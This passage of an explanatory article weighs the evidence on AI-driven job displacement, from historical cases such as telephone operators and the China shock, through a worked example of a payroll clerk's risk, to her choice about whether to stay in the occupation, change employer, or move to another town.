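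Anthropic compared its usage score with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2024–34 employment projections. Each additional 10 percentage points of observed exposure was associated with projected growth 0.6 percentage points lower. The theoretical score alone was not related to projected growth. This is weak support for the usage score, partly because the Bureau used exposure scores to choose which occupations to study for AI's effects. The Bureau's past projections have also usually got the direction of change right, but they have been little more accurate than simply extending earlier trends.

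Studies of employment since ChatGPT's release have found conflicting results. EIG's *AI and Jobs* (2025) examined several labour market outcomes and got similar results with all five of its exposure measures. According to Brookings, the EIG paper's central finding was that unemployment rose less among the more exposed workers. The Stanford payroll study, by contrast, found falling employment among young workers in exposed occupations. Anthropic found a barely statistically significant 14% drop in the rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in those occupations, and no drop among older workers.

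These findings can be compatible. A graduate who never gets a first clerical job may not be counted as an unemployed clerk, so slow hiring can leave the unemployment rate for clerks unchanged. The cause of the slowdown is harder to establish. Brookings describes a study in which job postings fell more in exposed occupations but started falling in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. That timing fits rising interest rates better than AI.

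Some recent data point more clearly to a decline. The Daily Herald reported that employment in 18 occupations that government statisticians had identified as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. Without medical secretaries and assistants, whose numbers were growing quickly, employment in the group fell by 1.6%.

### Why exposed occupations can grow

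Medical secretaries have an exposure score of 62%, higher than the payroll clerk's 50%, yet healthcare is expanding fast enough to need more of them. AI can also raise demand itself by making an occupation's output cheaper. Suppose that AI cuts the labour needed for each unit of output by a share s, that labour is the only cost, and that employers pass the whole saving on to customers. If ε is the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%, employment changes by the ratio:

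L₁/L₀ = (1 − s)^(1 − ε)

With a labour saving of 25%, employment falls by 25% if customers buy no more than before (ε = 0), stays the same if ε = 1, and rises by a third if ε = 2. Software may be near the upper end of this range, because cheap software makes many new projects worthwhile. Payroll is probably close to zero, because a firm with 200 employees needs 200 payslips each payday however little they cost.

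A worker's risk also depends on how AI's effects are spread across her tasks. *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”* (Papanikolaou, 2025) contrasts telephone operators, whose whole job automatic switching replaced, with economists who get a tool for filing expenses. The economists can spend the time they save on research, and demand for them may rise. In work that the paper describes, high average exposure reduced employment in an occupation, but exposure concentrated in a few tasks offset some of that loss. The payroll clerk looks more like the telephone operator, since AI could speed up tasks that fill 90% of her week.

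Experienced workers can lose out even in a growing occupation. Papanikolaou describes research on American workers from 1980 to 2010 that found that technologies that raised demand for an occupation modestly reduced the earnings of people already in it, while new entrants earned more. The losses were larger for older workers and those who out-earned others in the same occupation and industry. A payroll department that starts hiring people to supervise AI agents might therefore grow but still let go of a clerk valued for twelve years' knowledge of the old system.

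### What happened to 25 earlier occupations

In October 2026, Goldman Sachs studied 25 occupations that technology had hit especially hard, including typists, telephone operators, bank tellers and payroll clerks. *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！* (赵), a Chinese news report on the research, lists all 25. Employment fell by about 25% on average in the five years after the technology arrived, and by nearly 60% for photo processors. The average fall was about 5.6% a year, three times the rate that the official projection implies for payroll clerks.

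Goldman's sample is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. It was limited to occupations where technology had greatly reduced the need for labour, so the average leaves out exposed occupations that adapted or grew.

These occupations shrank mainly because more people left them. The annual departure rate, which includes resignations as well as dismissals, rose in 19 of the 25, by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The hiring rate fell in only 13, by an average of 0.7 points. In the Stanford study, by contrast, AI's apparent effect so far has come mainly through reduced hiring.

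One possible reason for the difference is that Goldman's historical data include recessions, when firms cut more of the jobs that technology has made unnecessary, while the United States has not had a recession since ChatGPT appeared. Leaving a vacancy unfilled is also cheaper and less disruptive than dismissing someone. If this explanation is right, departures could rise in the next recession. But the older figures include people who left by choice, perhaps because they saw little future in the job, so the figures don't show how many were dismissed.

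Older workers may lose more by leaving a job. In *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that workers aged 35 and over are taking about five weeks longer to find a job, and that their new jobs are also exposed to AI.

### Who could adapt

Exposure scores leave out how well a worker would cope with losing the job. Manning and Aguirre's adaptive capacity index tries to measure this for 356 occupations with four components:

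- **Liquid savings:** the median worker's wealth excluding homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt.
- **Age:** the share of workers who are 55 or older, which lowers the score.
- **Local job density:** how many jobs of any kind there are per square mile where the occupation's workers are.
- **Skill transferability:** how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.

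Manning and Aguirre measure how far each occupation is from the average on each component, in standard deviations. They cap extreme values, average the four results with equal weight, and rank occupations by the result. A score of 75% means the occupation's average worker has more capacity to adapt than 75% of American workers.

Many workers in jobs that are highly exposed to AI have a good capacity to adapt if they are displaced. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity. Another 6.1 million workers, about 86% of them women, are in occupations that combine high exposure with capacity in the bottom quarter. Payroll clerks and financial analysts both have exposure scores of 50%, but the clerks'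 capacity score is 15% and the analysts' is 99%.

Papanikolaou, commenting on an earlier draft, argued that the weights should reflect how much each component helps people withstand displacement. Equal weighting lets high savings cancel out poor skill transferability, even if one matters far more than the other. He also suggested a version that included housing, the main form of saving for many families, and noted that future earnings make up more of younger workers' lifetime wealth. Manning and Aguirre chose equal weights for simplicity and found that the broad pattern held under other methods, though Manning and colleagues warn that the scores of individual occupations are more sensitive to the method.

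The index also describes occupations rather than individuals, so a payroll clerk who lives in a large city and has savings to cover a year's spending could be much better placed than the 15% suggests. The 45-year-old payroll clerk can ask the same four questions about herself, and she is younger than the workers who lower her occupation's score.

Her answer on skills needs particular care because the jobs most like hers may also be shrinking. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* projects a 6% decline in that occupation by 2035. The index adjusts only slightly for such declines, since a 6% fall reduces an occupation's weight by 6%. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the index works best when one worker loses a job while related occupations remain stable. If displacement is broad, the number of available jobs could matter more than the worker's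 own characteristics.

### Signs to watch

Manning and Aguirre note that researchers still have no strong measure of who will lose a job to AI. The clerk can instead watch for changes in her own occupation and workplace, although none of them would mean that a layoff is certain.

Every few months, she could count the payroll vacancies within commuting distance and compare them with vacancies for other work. If both fall, interest rates or a weak local economy may be the cause. If only payroll vacancies keep falling, she has more reason to worry about her occupation and about how long she would need to find another job in it.

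Junior hiring may change before anyone dismisses an experienced worker. In a June 2026 survey cited by the Miami Herald, one in three employers had replaced entry-level roles with AI instead of hiring. If a junior clerk leaves and the employer doesn't fill the post, the remaining clerks should find out who or what took over the work. A temporary budget freeze is less worrying than software that has made the post unnecessary.

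A job is more exposed when software completes whole tasks than when it only helps with them. In the example above, computing wages and checking time sheets take up 45% of the clerk's week. If software took over both tasks in a department of three clerks with similar duties, the remaining work would fill only 1.65 full-time jobs. The employer could find other work for the clerks, but it could also manage with two.

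The employer's finances may determine when it acts on that saving. In Goldman's industry data, a 1% productivity gain from technology typically raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Lichtenberg reports that the effect was 0.1 to 0.2 points larger when unemployment was already rising. The clerk is probably most at risk when software already does much of the payroll and her employer's sales start to fall, because the firm then has a reason to cut clerks and knows it can manage with fewer.

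## Staying in or leaving an occupation that machines are taking over

A worker in a shrinking occupation can reconsider each year whether to leave it. Leaving early means giving up pay that depends on her experience, but if she stays, she may later have to look for work alongside many others from the same occupation.

For a single year, the choice comes down to three quantities. Let c be the pay she would give up this year by moving now. Let p be the extra chance of losing her job this year if she stays, compared with the job she could move to. Let D be how much worse off displacement would leave her than a move she had planned. Ignoring risk aversion, she does better to leave now if:

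p × D > c

Americans who quit usually can't claim unemployment benefits, so in this section "leaving" means accepting another job rather than resigning to look for one. The evidence from earlier technologies is mostly about D and about which workers have the most to lose by waiting.

### The telephone operators of 1920–40

In 1920, AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and about half its workers were telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next two decades, mechanical switches that responded to a dial on the customer's telephone replaced most local operators. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies what happened to the women who had been operators and to those who reached working age after them.

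The paper can separate the effect of the new switches from other changes because AT&T's regional companies converted cities to dial telephones at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, converted only in March 1939. For the fourteen years in between, Lowell gives some idea of what would have happened in Lawrence without the switches. The paper extends this comparison to 2,845 cities with populations of up to 100,000, of which 261 had converted by 1940.

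The timing of a city's conversion depended mainly on its population, because manual switching became much more costly as a network grew. Young women's employment had also followed similar paths in both groups of cities before the conversions. These facts make it less likely that AT&T favoured cities where jobs for women were already growing, which would have made the comparison misleading.

When a city converted, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Yet women who entered the labour market later were about as likely to have a job as earlier entrants had been. Among white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group that supplied most operators, the share working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points and the share with any job rose by 0.03 points. The estimate for overall employment is imprecise, with a 95% range from a fall of about 0.8 points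 to a rise of about 0.9. A fall in employment as large as the fall in operator jobs is unlikely, but the data don't exclude it.

Some of these younger women became typists and secretaries, who earned about as much as operators, and others became waitresses, who earned less. On average, their occupations paid about 1% less. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests employers found new uses for the available workers. This happened less in cities that depended on manufacturing and during the Great Depression. Later cohorts also had no experience as operators to lose, since they chose their occupations after the jobs had gone.

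Existing operators fared worse. Many changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees on the genealogy website FamilySearch to link about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhood, and checked whether the gap between them changed more in cities that converted.

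Ten years later, operators from converted cities were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those from other cities, and about 4 points less likely to be working at all. The employment gap was about 7 points among those who had been over 25. The women still working were in occupations that paid about 5% less. These figures probably understate the harm, because the researchers had to use the typical pay for each woman's occupation, and a census every ten years misses unemployment in between. In a government survey published in 1933, 51 of 78 displaced operators had work a year later, but many had spent time unemployed and earned less than before.

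Some operators kept their jobs because telephone companies still needed experienced staff for long-distance and emergency calls. The share of the industry's operators who were young, white, American-born women fell from 69% in 1920 to 28% in 1940, as operating became an older woman's job. The payroll clerk might also keep her job if her employer needed one person to handle overtime disputes, but she would be competing with her colleagues for that position.

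### Occupational decline in Sweden

Swedish workers lost much less, on average, when their occupations shrank. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) follows people of prime working age from their 1985 occupation until 2013. It counts an occupation as declining if its US employment fell by at least 25% after the mid-1980s. US figures are less likely to reflect something peculiar to the Swedish workers in the study, and the same occupations tended to shrink in Sweden too.

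The researchers compare workers in declining occupations with others of the same sex and similar age, education, income and location. After these adjustments, the two groups were also alike on the measures of cognitive and other skills in Swedish records. Selection is therefore less of a problem than in most studies of people who change occupation, although the occupations could still have differed in unmeasured ways.

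Workers who started in a declining occupation earned about 5% less over 1986–2013 than similar workers in other occupations, but only about 2% less than people in similar occupations and industries. These losses add up to about 7 to 17 months of average earnings. These estimates may overstate the harm, because workers in other occupations probably gained from the technologies that caused the decline.

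The lowest-paid third of workers in each declining occupation lost 8% to 11%, or 2.2 to 3.1 years' earnings. This is surprising under the simplest economic model, in which people can change occupation freely. Suppose typists' pay falls and they can become cashiers. The worst typists lose little, because they can earn almost as much by becoming cashiers, while the best typists may be only average cashiers and so have more to lose. The Swedish losses are easier to explain if moving is harder for people who would be less able in the new occupation, perhaps because they take longer to find a job. Some of them also move only after losing their old job, whereas high earners can leave before their employer cuts jobs.

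The speed of the job losses probably explains much of the contrast with the telephone operators. A conversion took a few minutes and removed most of a city's operator jobs, nearly all of them with one employer. Swedish occupations shrank over decades, often substantially, but slowly enough for employers to manage the decline through retirements and reduced hiring.

Whether retirements alone can shrink an occupation depends on how fast employment falls. If careers last forty years and an occupation's workers are spread evenly by age, roughly 2.5% retire each year. The official projection for American payroll clerks implies that employment will fall by about 1.8% a year, which retirements alone could cover. At 5.6% a year, the average for the 25 occupations that Goldman Sachs studied, more than half the reduction would have to come from resignations, transfers and dismissals. Even at the slower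 rate, some clerks could be dismissed, because vacancies don't always arise at the firms that want to cut jobs.

Sweden also had strong unions, generous public spending to help people back into work, and retraining programmes that other research suggests raised earnings. In declining occupations, unemployment accounted for about a third of lost employment and retraining for just under a tenth, while middle-aged workers retired slightly earlier. But these institutions can't fully explain why losses were modest, since Edin and colleagues report similar, though less precisely estimated, losses in the United States. Losses in Sweden were worse during the recessions of the early 1990s and 2008. A worker in a gradually shrinking occupation often has time to wait, but she may have little warning before that time runs out.

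### Skills that the next employer won't pay for

Waiting to leave an occupation costs a worker more in earnings if the occupation comes to require skills the worker hasn't learned. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) measure changes in occupations by the skills employers requested in online job advertisements. They estimate that technological change accounts for 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss. Displaced workers often lack the skills that new jobs in their old occupation require, so they move to occupations that still use their skills but pay less.

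For example, an employer might keep the payroll clerk working with an old program for years because she knows its faults. By then, other firms may want someone who can supervise AI agents and check their work. Her pay won't reflect the gap until she loses the job, but she can find it earlier by reading payroll job advertisements and noting which requirements she doesn't meet. The 45% is an average across many occupations, so she can't tell from it how much of her own loss she could prevent by learning those skills.

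The best-paid workers can lose income to new technology even if they keep their jobs. *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2021) compares the wording of important patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks, then uses Social Security records to track workers' pay after related inventions appeared. A typical increase in exposure (one standard deviation) reduced average earnings by about 2% over the next five years. The losses were largest for older workers and for the best-paid within an occupation and industry, who lost more than 4%.

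Lower-paid workers lost earnings mainly because they lost their jobs, especially if their work was routine. Job loss explained only a modest part of the fall in earnings among the highest-paid workers, and the researchers think some of these workers' expertise had become obsolete. Their earnings also fell more in occupations that required more experience.

The Swedish study found the largest losses among low earners, and the American one found them among high earners. These findings may be compatible, because the studies cover different periods and occupations. The American study measures pay in the five years after a technology appears, even in occupations that may be growing, while the Swedish study covers nearly three decades in occupations that shrank. High earners may lose ground at first and later recover by moving to other occupations.

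How easily workers can change occupation depends partly on how specialised they are. Ek (2025) found that generalists leave routine work sooner than specialists. Generalists give up less by leaving, because their abilities are worth nearly as much in other occupations. A clerk who is equally good at payroll and at organising an office has a smaller c in the decision rule than one who excels only at payroll, so she has less reason to wait for her pay to fall before she leaves.

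### What happened to Americans whom technology displaced

Goldman Sachs published two studies of displaced workers in 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported on the first in April, in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*. That study follows more than 20,000 Americans from two generations, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s. The bank's economists identified the occupations that technology had hit hardest in each decade since 1980 and tracked people who lost jobs in them.

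Over the ten years after losing a job, these workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who were never displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. They also took about a month longer to find work. Many moved down to more routine jobs that required less analysis and fewer social skills, much as Braxton and Taska's explanation would predict. Those who lost their jobs in a recession took another three weeks to find work, relative to other displaced workers, and were more likely to become unemployed again.

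Among workers displaced by technology, those who were young, college-educated and urban lost about half as much as others. They changed occupations more readily and more often moved into analytical work. But people displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 accumulated less wealth over time, largely because they bought homes later. The bank also found that displaced workers who retrained did somewhat better, though the workers who chose to retrain might have done better anyway.

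The October study looks for the same pattern among the first workers displaced from jobs exposed to AI. It uses a government survey with more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. Those displaced from exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, according to Lichtenberg. The delay in returning to full-time work was about three weeks for people under 35 and five for older workers. Younger workers also took fewer temporary jobs in the meantime. The payroll clerk would lose about $4,800 in five weeks without pay, much less than she could lose if her next job paid less for years.

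A new job that is also exposed to AI, as many older workers' new jobs were, carries the same risk. A clerk who moves from payroll to bookkeeping might take a pay cut without reducing p by much.

The study also found that workers from exposed jobs were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after losing them. That figure deserves less weight because the survey took place in January 2026, when few people who had lost a job since the start of 2025 could have been out of work for a full year. The study also classifies workers by the job they lost, whether or not AI was the reason. Employers attributed 120,136 announced job cuts to AI in the first nine months of 2026, or 21% of all announced cuts, but they laid off 1.6 million people in September alone. A general slump in office hiring could have caused some of the same delays.

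### The case for staying

An occupation that people expect to disappear can pay better for a while. Young workers have reason to avoid it, so employers who still need the work done have to pay more to attract the few who are willing. *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2023) is named for this extra pay and gives the historical example of teamsters, who drove horse-drawn wagons before motor trucks took over. As trucks came closer to widespread use, the number of teamsters fell, while their average age and wages rose.

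As a simplified example, suppose a newcomer could earn $45,000 a year in a safe occupation. A threatened occupation has a 5% chance each year of disappearing, which would cost the newcomer $60,000 in lost pay and retraining. The newcomer needs an extra $3,000 a year (5% of $60,000) to accept that risk, so employers in the threatened occupation have to offer about $48,000.

The same extra pay doesn't compensate all existing workers equally. Someone planning to retire next year would lose little if the occupation vanished, so the $3,000 is nearly all gain. A 45-year-old specialist who stands to lose $120,000 would need $6,000 a year to break even. This also helps explain why the remaining teamsters were older.

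The argument assumes that newcomers see the threat coming and have better options. It also assumes that employers compete for workers and keep needing them until the new technology arrives, and that the arrival date is uncertain, since otherwise people could leave just before it. Even if these assumptions hold, higher wages give employers another reason to automate. Truck driving may fit the assumptions, because a self-driving truck replaces little of the driver's work until it can drive alone. Payroll fits less well, because software can take over one task at a time and reduce the demand for clerks long before it replaces them all.

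Lichtenberg reports that, according to Goldman, American students are increasingly choosing degrees that lead to jobs with less AI exposure. This may leave fewer applicants for the more exposed jobs, but a shortage of applicants raises pay only if employers still want to hire, and recent Danish evidence suggests that many firms using AI want fewer workers.

*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026) follows Danish firms that first used AI in 2023 and compares each firm's employment with its earlier trend. By late 2025, employment at these firms had fallen 11% further below trend than at firms that hadn't adopted AI. All of the gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time workers. These smaller firms had mostly reduced hiring instead of laying people off, and employment in their AI-exposed occupations was 25% below trend. Wages did not change.

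This supports staying in the short run for someone who already has a job, since her employer may shrink without dismissing her. But wages have not changed, so there is no sign yet of obsolescence rents, and fewer vacancies would make losing her job later more costly. Denmark's experience could also be a poor guide to what American firms will do in a recession.

### Leaving a failing employer

A payroll clerk may need to leave her employer before she needs to leave payroll work. In the Pennsylvania data, workers' earnings began slipping about three years before a mass layoff, so staying at a failing firm can lower a worker's pay even before the job ends. *Labor Turnover before Plant Closure* (Schwerdt 2011) found that Austrian workers who left shortly before a plant closed lost less than those who stayed until the end.

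Selection is a serious problem in this comparison because people with the best prospects tend to get other offers first, so leaving early may have helped them less than it appears. Still, the clerk can benefit from looking early without resigning. She can apply for other jobs while she is still being paid and see whether any offer is good enough to take. If her employer has announced severance pay for those who stay until a closing date, she should count losing it as a cost of leaving before then.

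### When leaving pays

The earlier calculation put the payroll clerk's loss from displacement at $70,400 over ten years. Suppose she can instead move now to an occupation that is safe from automation but pays a fixed amount less each year. Using the same 3% discount rate, D is $70,400 minus the ten-year cost of that pay cut. The last column shows how high her extra risk of displacement has to be before moving now is worthwhile:

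| Annual pay cut from moving (c) | Cost of the pay cut over ten years | Extra loss if displaced (D) | Break-even annual risk (c ÷ D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $8,530 | $61,870 | 1.6% |
| $3,500 | $29,860 | $40,540 | 8.6% |
| $6,000 | $51,180 | $19,220 | 31% |

At an extra risk of 2% a year, she should accept a $1,000 pay cut but not a $3,500 one. Even in 1983, only about 5% of American workers with long-held jobs lost them in mass layoffs, so she would need strong evidence about her own employer or occupation to justify the larger cut. A bigger cut raises the break-even risk because it costs more each year and leaves her less to lose from displacement.

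The clerk should repeat the calculation at least once a year, because her risk and her other options can change. Lichtenberg reports that firms tend to save automation layoffs for downturns, so she shouldn't wait until the risk is obvious. If she expects good offers to disappear in a recession, she should move at a somewhat lower risk than the table suggests.

Workers with transferable skills have more reason to move early because they take a smaller pay cut. A generalist who can change occupation for $1,000 a year less has little reason to wait once her work starts to disappear. A specialist facing a $6,000 cut usually does better to stay, learn whatever new skills payroll employers are asking for, and look for another occupation that would cut her pay less.

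Workers under about 35 usually have more reason to leave early because they have less experience to give up and more years in which to benefit from a better occupation. They also change occupations often anyway. Gaur (2026), in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, finds from online résumés that young workers move quickly into better-paid and less routine occupations during their first decade of work. But promotion within the same field, such as from junior clerk to payroll manager, may not protect them. In Gaur's model, automating one occupation can lead to more automation further up the same career ladder.

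For older workers, the choice depends heavily on whether they could find another job and whether they could afford to retire without one. Suppose a 62-year-old clerk plans to work three more years and could move now to a safer job that pays $3,500 a year less. If displacement would reduce her pay as in the example above, the break-even risk is about 15%, and she should probably stay. If nobody would hire her again, she would lose about $141,000 in pay, and the break-even risk falls to 2.7%. She can still risk staying if her savings and pension would let her retire early. If she needs those three years of wages, a safer job is worth a modest pay cut even when her current one looks fairly secure.

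## Changing employer, industry or town

A worker can also hedge by doing the same job somewhere else. The payroll clerk could move from a furniture maker to a hospital, or look for payroll work in a larger city. The best evidence on moves like these comes from the China shock, which hit some American industries and towns hard while others kept hiring.

### What Chinese imports did to workers

China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 2% in 1990 to 12% in 2007. Between 1991 and 2007, American manufacturing employment fell from 18.3 million to 13.9 million. Factories were also automating during those years, so economists have to separate the effect of Chinese imports from everything else. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2014), in *Trade Adjustment*, do this by comparing workers whose industries faced very different growth in imports. They measure an industry's exposure as:

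exposure = growth in yearly US imports from China, 1991–2007 ÷ US purchases of the industry's goods in 1991

An industry's exposure is 7.3 percentage points if Americans bought $10 billion of its goods in 1991 and yearly imports of those goods from China then grew by $730 million. Average exposure was 16.7 points for clothing, footwear and textiles, but 0.6 for food and tobacco.

Comparing industries by this measure alone could mislead. If Americans wanted more furniture, Chinese imports and American furniture jobs would both grow, and the imports would look less harmful than they were. The researchers therefore use an instrument, a measure that tracks Chinese imports but should have no other link to American workers' earnings. Their instrument is the growth of Chinese imports in eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. Better Chinese factories would raise imports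 in those countries as well as in America, whereas higher American demand for furniture wouldn't raise Germany's imports. The researchers predict each American industry's import growth from the other countries' figures and use the prediction to compare workers' earnings. In the simplest version of the analysis, this nearly doubles the estimated loss.

The method would fail if something other than imports, such as a new machine for sewing clothes, had hurt the same industries in every rich country. The researchers therefore compare workers within ten broad groups of manufacturing industries and adjust for computer investment and earlier trends. They also find that later import growth doesn't predict what people in the same industries earned between 1976 and 1991, so these industries were probably not already heading for lower pay.

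The main results cover about 508,000 Americans who had steady jobs from 1988 to 1991. Between 1992 and 2007, manufacturing workers in an industry at the 75th percentile of exposure earned less than those in an industry at the 25th percentile, and the total gap was 46% of a year's starting pay. For someone on $50,000, that is about $23,000 over sixteen years. This is far less than the $70,400 that displacement would cost the payroll clerk, because the average includes many people who never lost their jobs.

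Most of the loss came from lower earnings in years when people worked, and little from whole years without work. But the records count a year as worked even if someone worked a single day, so most spells of unemployment don't show up in them.

Exposed workers were also more likely to end up on Social Security Disability Insurance, the federal benefit for people whose health prevents them from working. The more exposed of the two workers was 0.6 percentage points more likely to ever receive it, and the extra benefits replaced only about 5% of the lost earnings. The effect was more than twice as large when the sample also included people with irregular work or very low pay. A payroll clerk who is well enough to work would probably get nothing from this programme.

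### Who recovered by changing jobs

Autor and colleagues split workers into thirds by their pay before the shock, relative to others of the same age. The table applies their estimates to the same comparison between a more exposed and a less exposed manufacturing worker. Each figure is a percentage of one year's starting pay, added up over the sixteen years:

| Earnings from | Lowest-paid third | Middle third | Highest-paid third |
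|---|---|---|---|
| First employer | −59% | −57% | −61% |
| Other manufacturers | +6% | +18% | +15% |
| Employers outside manufacturing* | −69% | −28% | +45% |
| All employers | −122% | −66% | −1% |

*Includes employers whose industry the records don't give. Columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

Workers in all three pay groups lost about the same amount at their first employer. High earners made up the loss at other employers, mostly outside manufacturing. The lowest-paid third made up almost nothing and lost more than a year's pay in total.

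Exposure also cut high earners' time with their first employer by about six months, compared with three or four months for everyone else. Low earners who left tended to go to other factories, where they were often exposed to Chinese imports again. Autor and colleagues calculate that workers' exposure after leaving their first employer would have been 60% lower if everyone who changed jobs had left manufacturing immediately.

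Selection may explain much of the difference between high and low earners, so it doesn't show that low earners should have left manufacturing too. Pay before the shock partly reflects education and ability, which also help people find good jobs in other industries. High earners also tended to leave before a mass layoff, many presumably by choice, while low earners more often left during one.

The low earners' results outside manufacturing also suggest this. Exposure barely changed how long they worked there, but they earned less per year. Some may have stayed in manufacturing because even a shrinking factory paid more than a shop or a warehouse would have. If so, staying was reasonable despite the risk of another shock. The estimate of high earners' overall loss is also imprecise. It is close to zero, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 29% of a year's pay to a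 gain of about 26%.

Long service also protected workers. Those with less than five years at their employer lost about a year's pay, compared with 12% of a year's pay for those with longer service. Long-serving workers lost more in the Swedish closures, but these American figures also include workers who kept their jobs. Long service seems to make losing a job less likely but more costly when it happens.

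For the payroll clerk, moving early to a new employer is a hedge only if the new job is less risky. Every industry has payrolls, so she can change industry without losing her occupation-specific skills. Moving from a furniture maker to a hospital would protect her if furniture sales collapsed. It would protect her much less if both employers planned to buy the same payroll software, just as moving to another exposed factory did little to protect workers in the China shock. She should also check whether she would lose an employer premium by moving.

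In an interview, she can ask how the hospital now handles the tasks that take up most of her week. If it has already automated them and still wants to hire someone, the job may be safer than one at a firm that hasn't started automating them.

### Places that recovered without their workers

In *Places versus people*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) test whether workers in a declining town can wait for new employers to arrive, following both towns and workers from 2000 to 2019. They use employment records from 43 states and divide the country into commuting zones, groups of counties where most people both live and work. A zone's exposure is the average growth in Chinese imports across its industries, weighted by how many people each industry employed there.

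The figures below compare a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation above average with an average zone. They are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000:

| Change in employment since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other industries | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Total | −0.3 | +2.1 |

By 2019, the more exposed zone had lost about one in seven of its manufacturing jobs and gained more than enough jobs outside manufacturing to replace them. But the share of its working-age people with jobs was about one percentage point lower, because its population had also grown.

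Few of the new jobs went to former factory workers. The recovery came mainly from people who had been under 18 in 2000 and from immigrants taking their first American job. Women and graduates also gained disproportionately. Hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants did much of the hiring. In the 2000 national earnings distribution, 62% of the net gain in jobs was in the lowest-paid third and only 6% was in the highest-paid third.

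A factory worker who was 45 in 2000 would have been 55 before total employment in the exposed zones began to outgrow employment elsewhere. For most of that decade, the exposed zones had fewer jobs than they would have had without the imports. The employment rate of people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 eventually came close to that of similar workers in less exposed zones, but the quality of their jobs did not. Autor and colleagues conclude that these workers did not fully recover their earnings, but that most stayed in the labour market and grew older in the same places as those places changed.

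By 2019, manufacturing workers in the more exposed zone were 1.6 percentage points less likely than those in an average zone to have a job in another commuting zone, and 2.5 points more likely to have left manufacturing for another job nearby. Because fewer workers left, most of these places did not empty out, even though fewer people moved in from other American zones.

Economists usually expect workers to leave a shrinking job market, so it is surprising that fewer people left. The researchers suggest that some couldn't afford to move or didn't want to leave family and friends. Falling house prices may have made staying cheaper, and other places they might have gone were often losing factory jobs too. The data can't separate these explanations, which imply different hedges. Savings would help someone who can't afford to move, but they wouldn't make jobs easier to find in the new town.

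These estimates compare places with one another, so they leave out any effect Chinese imports had on the whole country at once. They also don't show whether the people who stayed would have earned more by leaving, which researchers need to study by following people who moved.

### Does moving town raise earnings?

In Norway, displaced workers who moved did worse on average than those who stayed. *Job Loss and Regional Mobility* (Huttunen, Møen and Salvanes, 2018) follows workers aged 25 to 50 who lost jobs between 1991 and 2001 because their workplace closed or shrank sharply, and measures their losses relative to workers who were not displaced.

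Moving was rare. Within two years, 2.7% of displaced men and 3.1% of displaced women lived in a different labour market region, compared with 1.7% and 1.8% of other workers. In the second year after job loss, earnings were down by:

| | Stayed | Moved |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.6% | 6.2% |
| Women | 2.6% | 10.0% |

These losses are smaller than the American ones partly because the Norwegian figures count unemployment benefits as earnings and unemployment was fairly low. After seven years, men who moved still had larger losses than men who stayed, at 4.0% against 1.3%. Adjusting for regional prices narrows the gap over time but doesn't remove it.

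Movers' incomes depended heavily on where they went. People who moved to one of Norway's five largest labour markets had no significant loss of income, and those who moved there from rural areas eventually earned more than before. People who moved to rural regions accounted for the entire average loss. Those who moved near their own or their partner's parents also lost more than those who moved to places without family.

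These differences suggest that many people didn't move for money. Someone may have wanted to return to her home town for years but stayed for a good job. Once she loses that job, moving no longer means giving up its wage. If she then takes a lower-paid job near her parents, her income falls after the move, but the move hasn't failed. Displaced movers were also more likely than stayers to separate from a partner, and male movers were more likely to have a child. Such events can affect both where people live and how much they work.

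The good results for workers who move to cities have the same weakness. People with a job offer in a city are more likely to move there, so Huttunen and colleagues treat their comparison as descriptive. Many of the movers may have had offers, so a worker who moves without one can't expect to do as well as their average.

Evidence from Finland is a little more favourable over the long run. *Job Displacement, Inter-Regional Mobility and Long-Term Earnings*, which covers 1995 to 2014, reports that losing a job raised the probability of moving by about 70%. Movers earned less than stayers at first, but the gap shrank, and men who moved eventually earned more than men who stayed. A displaced worker who judges a move by the first year's pay may therefore give up on it too early.

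### The families whom a volcano forced to move

A volcanic eruption in Iceland in 1973 comes closer to an experiment. Lava covered about a third of the houses in a fishing town, and its path had nothing to do with families' ambition or job offers. Families who lost their houses were much more likely to leave for good than those whose houses survived. *The Gift of Moving* (Nakamura, Sigurdsson and Steinsson, 2022) compares what happened to the two groups.

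Some families left even though their houses survived, and some returned after losing theirs. The researchers therefore estimate the effect of moving by dividing the difference in earnings by the difference in how many people moved:

effect of moving = difference in average earnings ÷ difference in the share who moved

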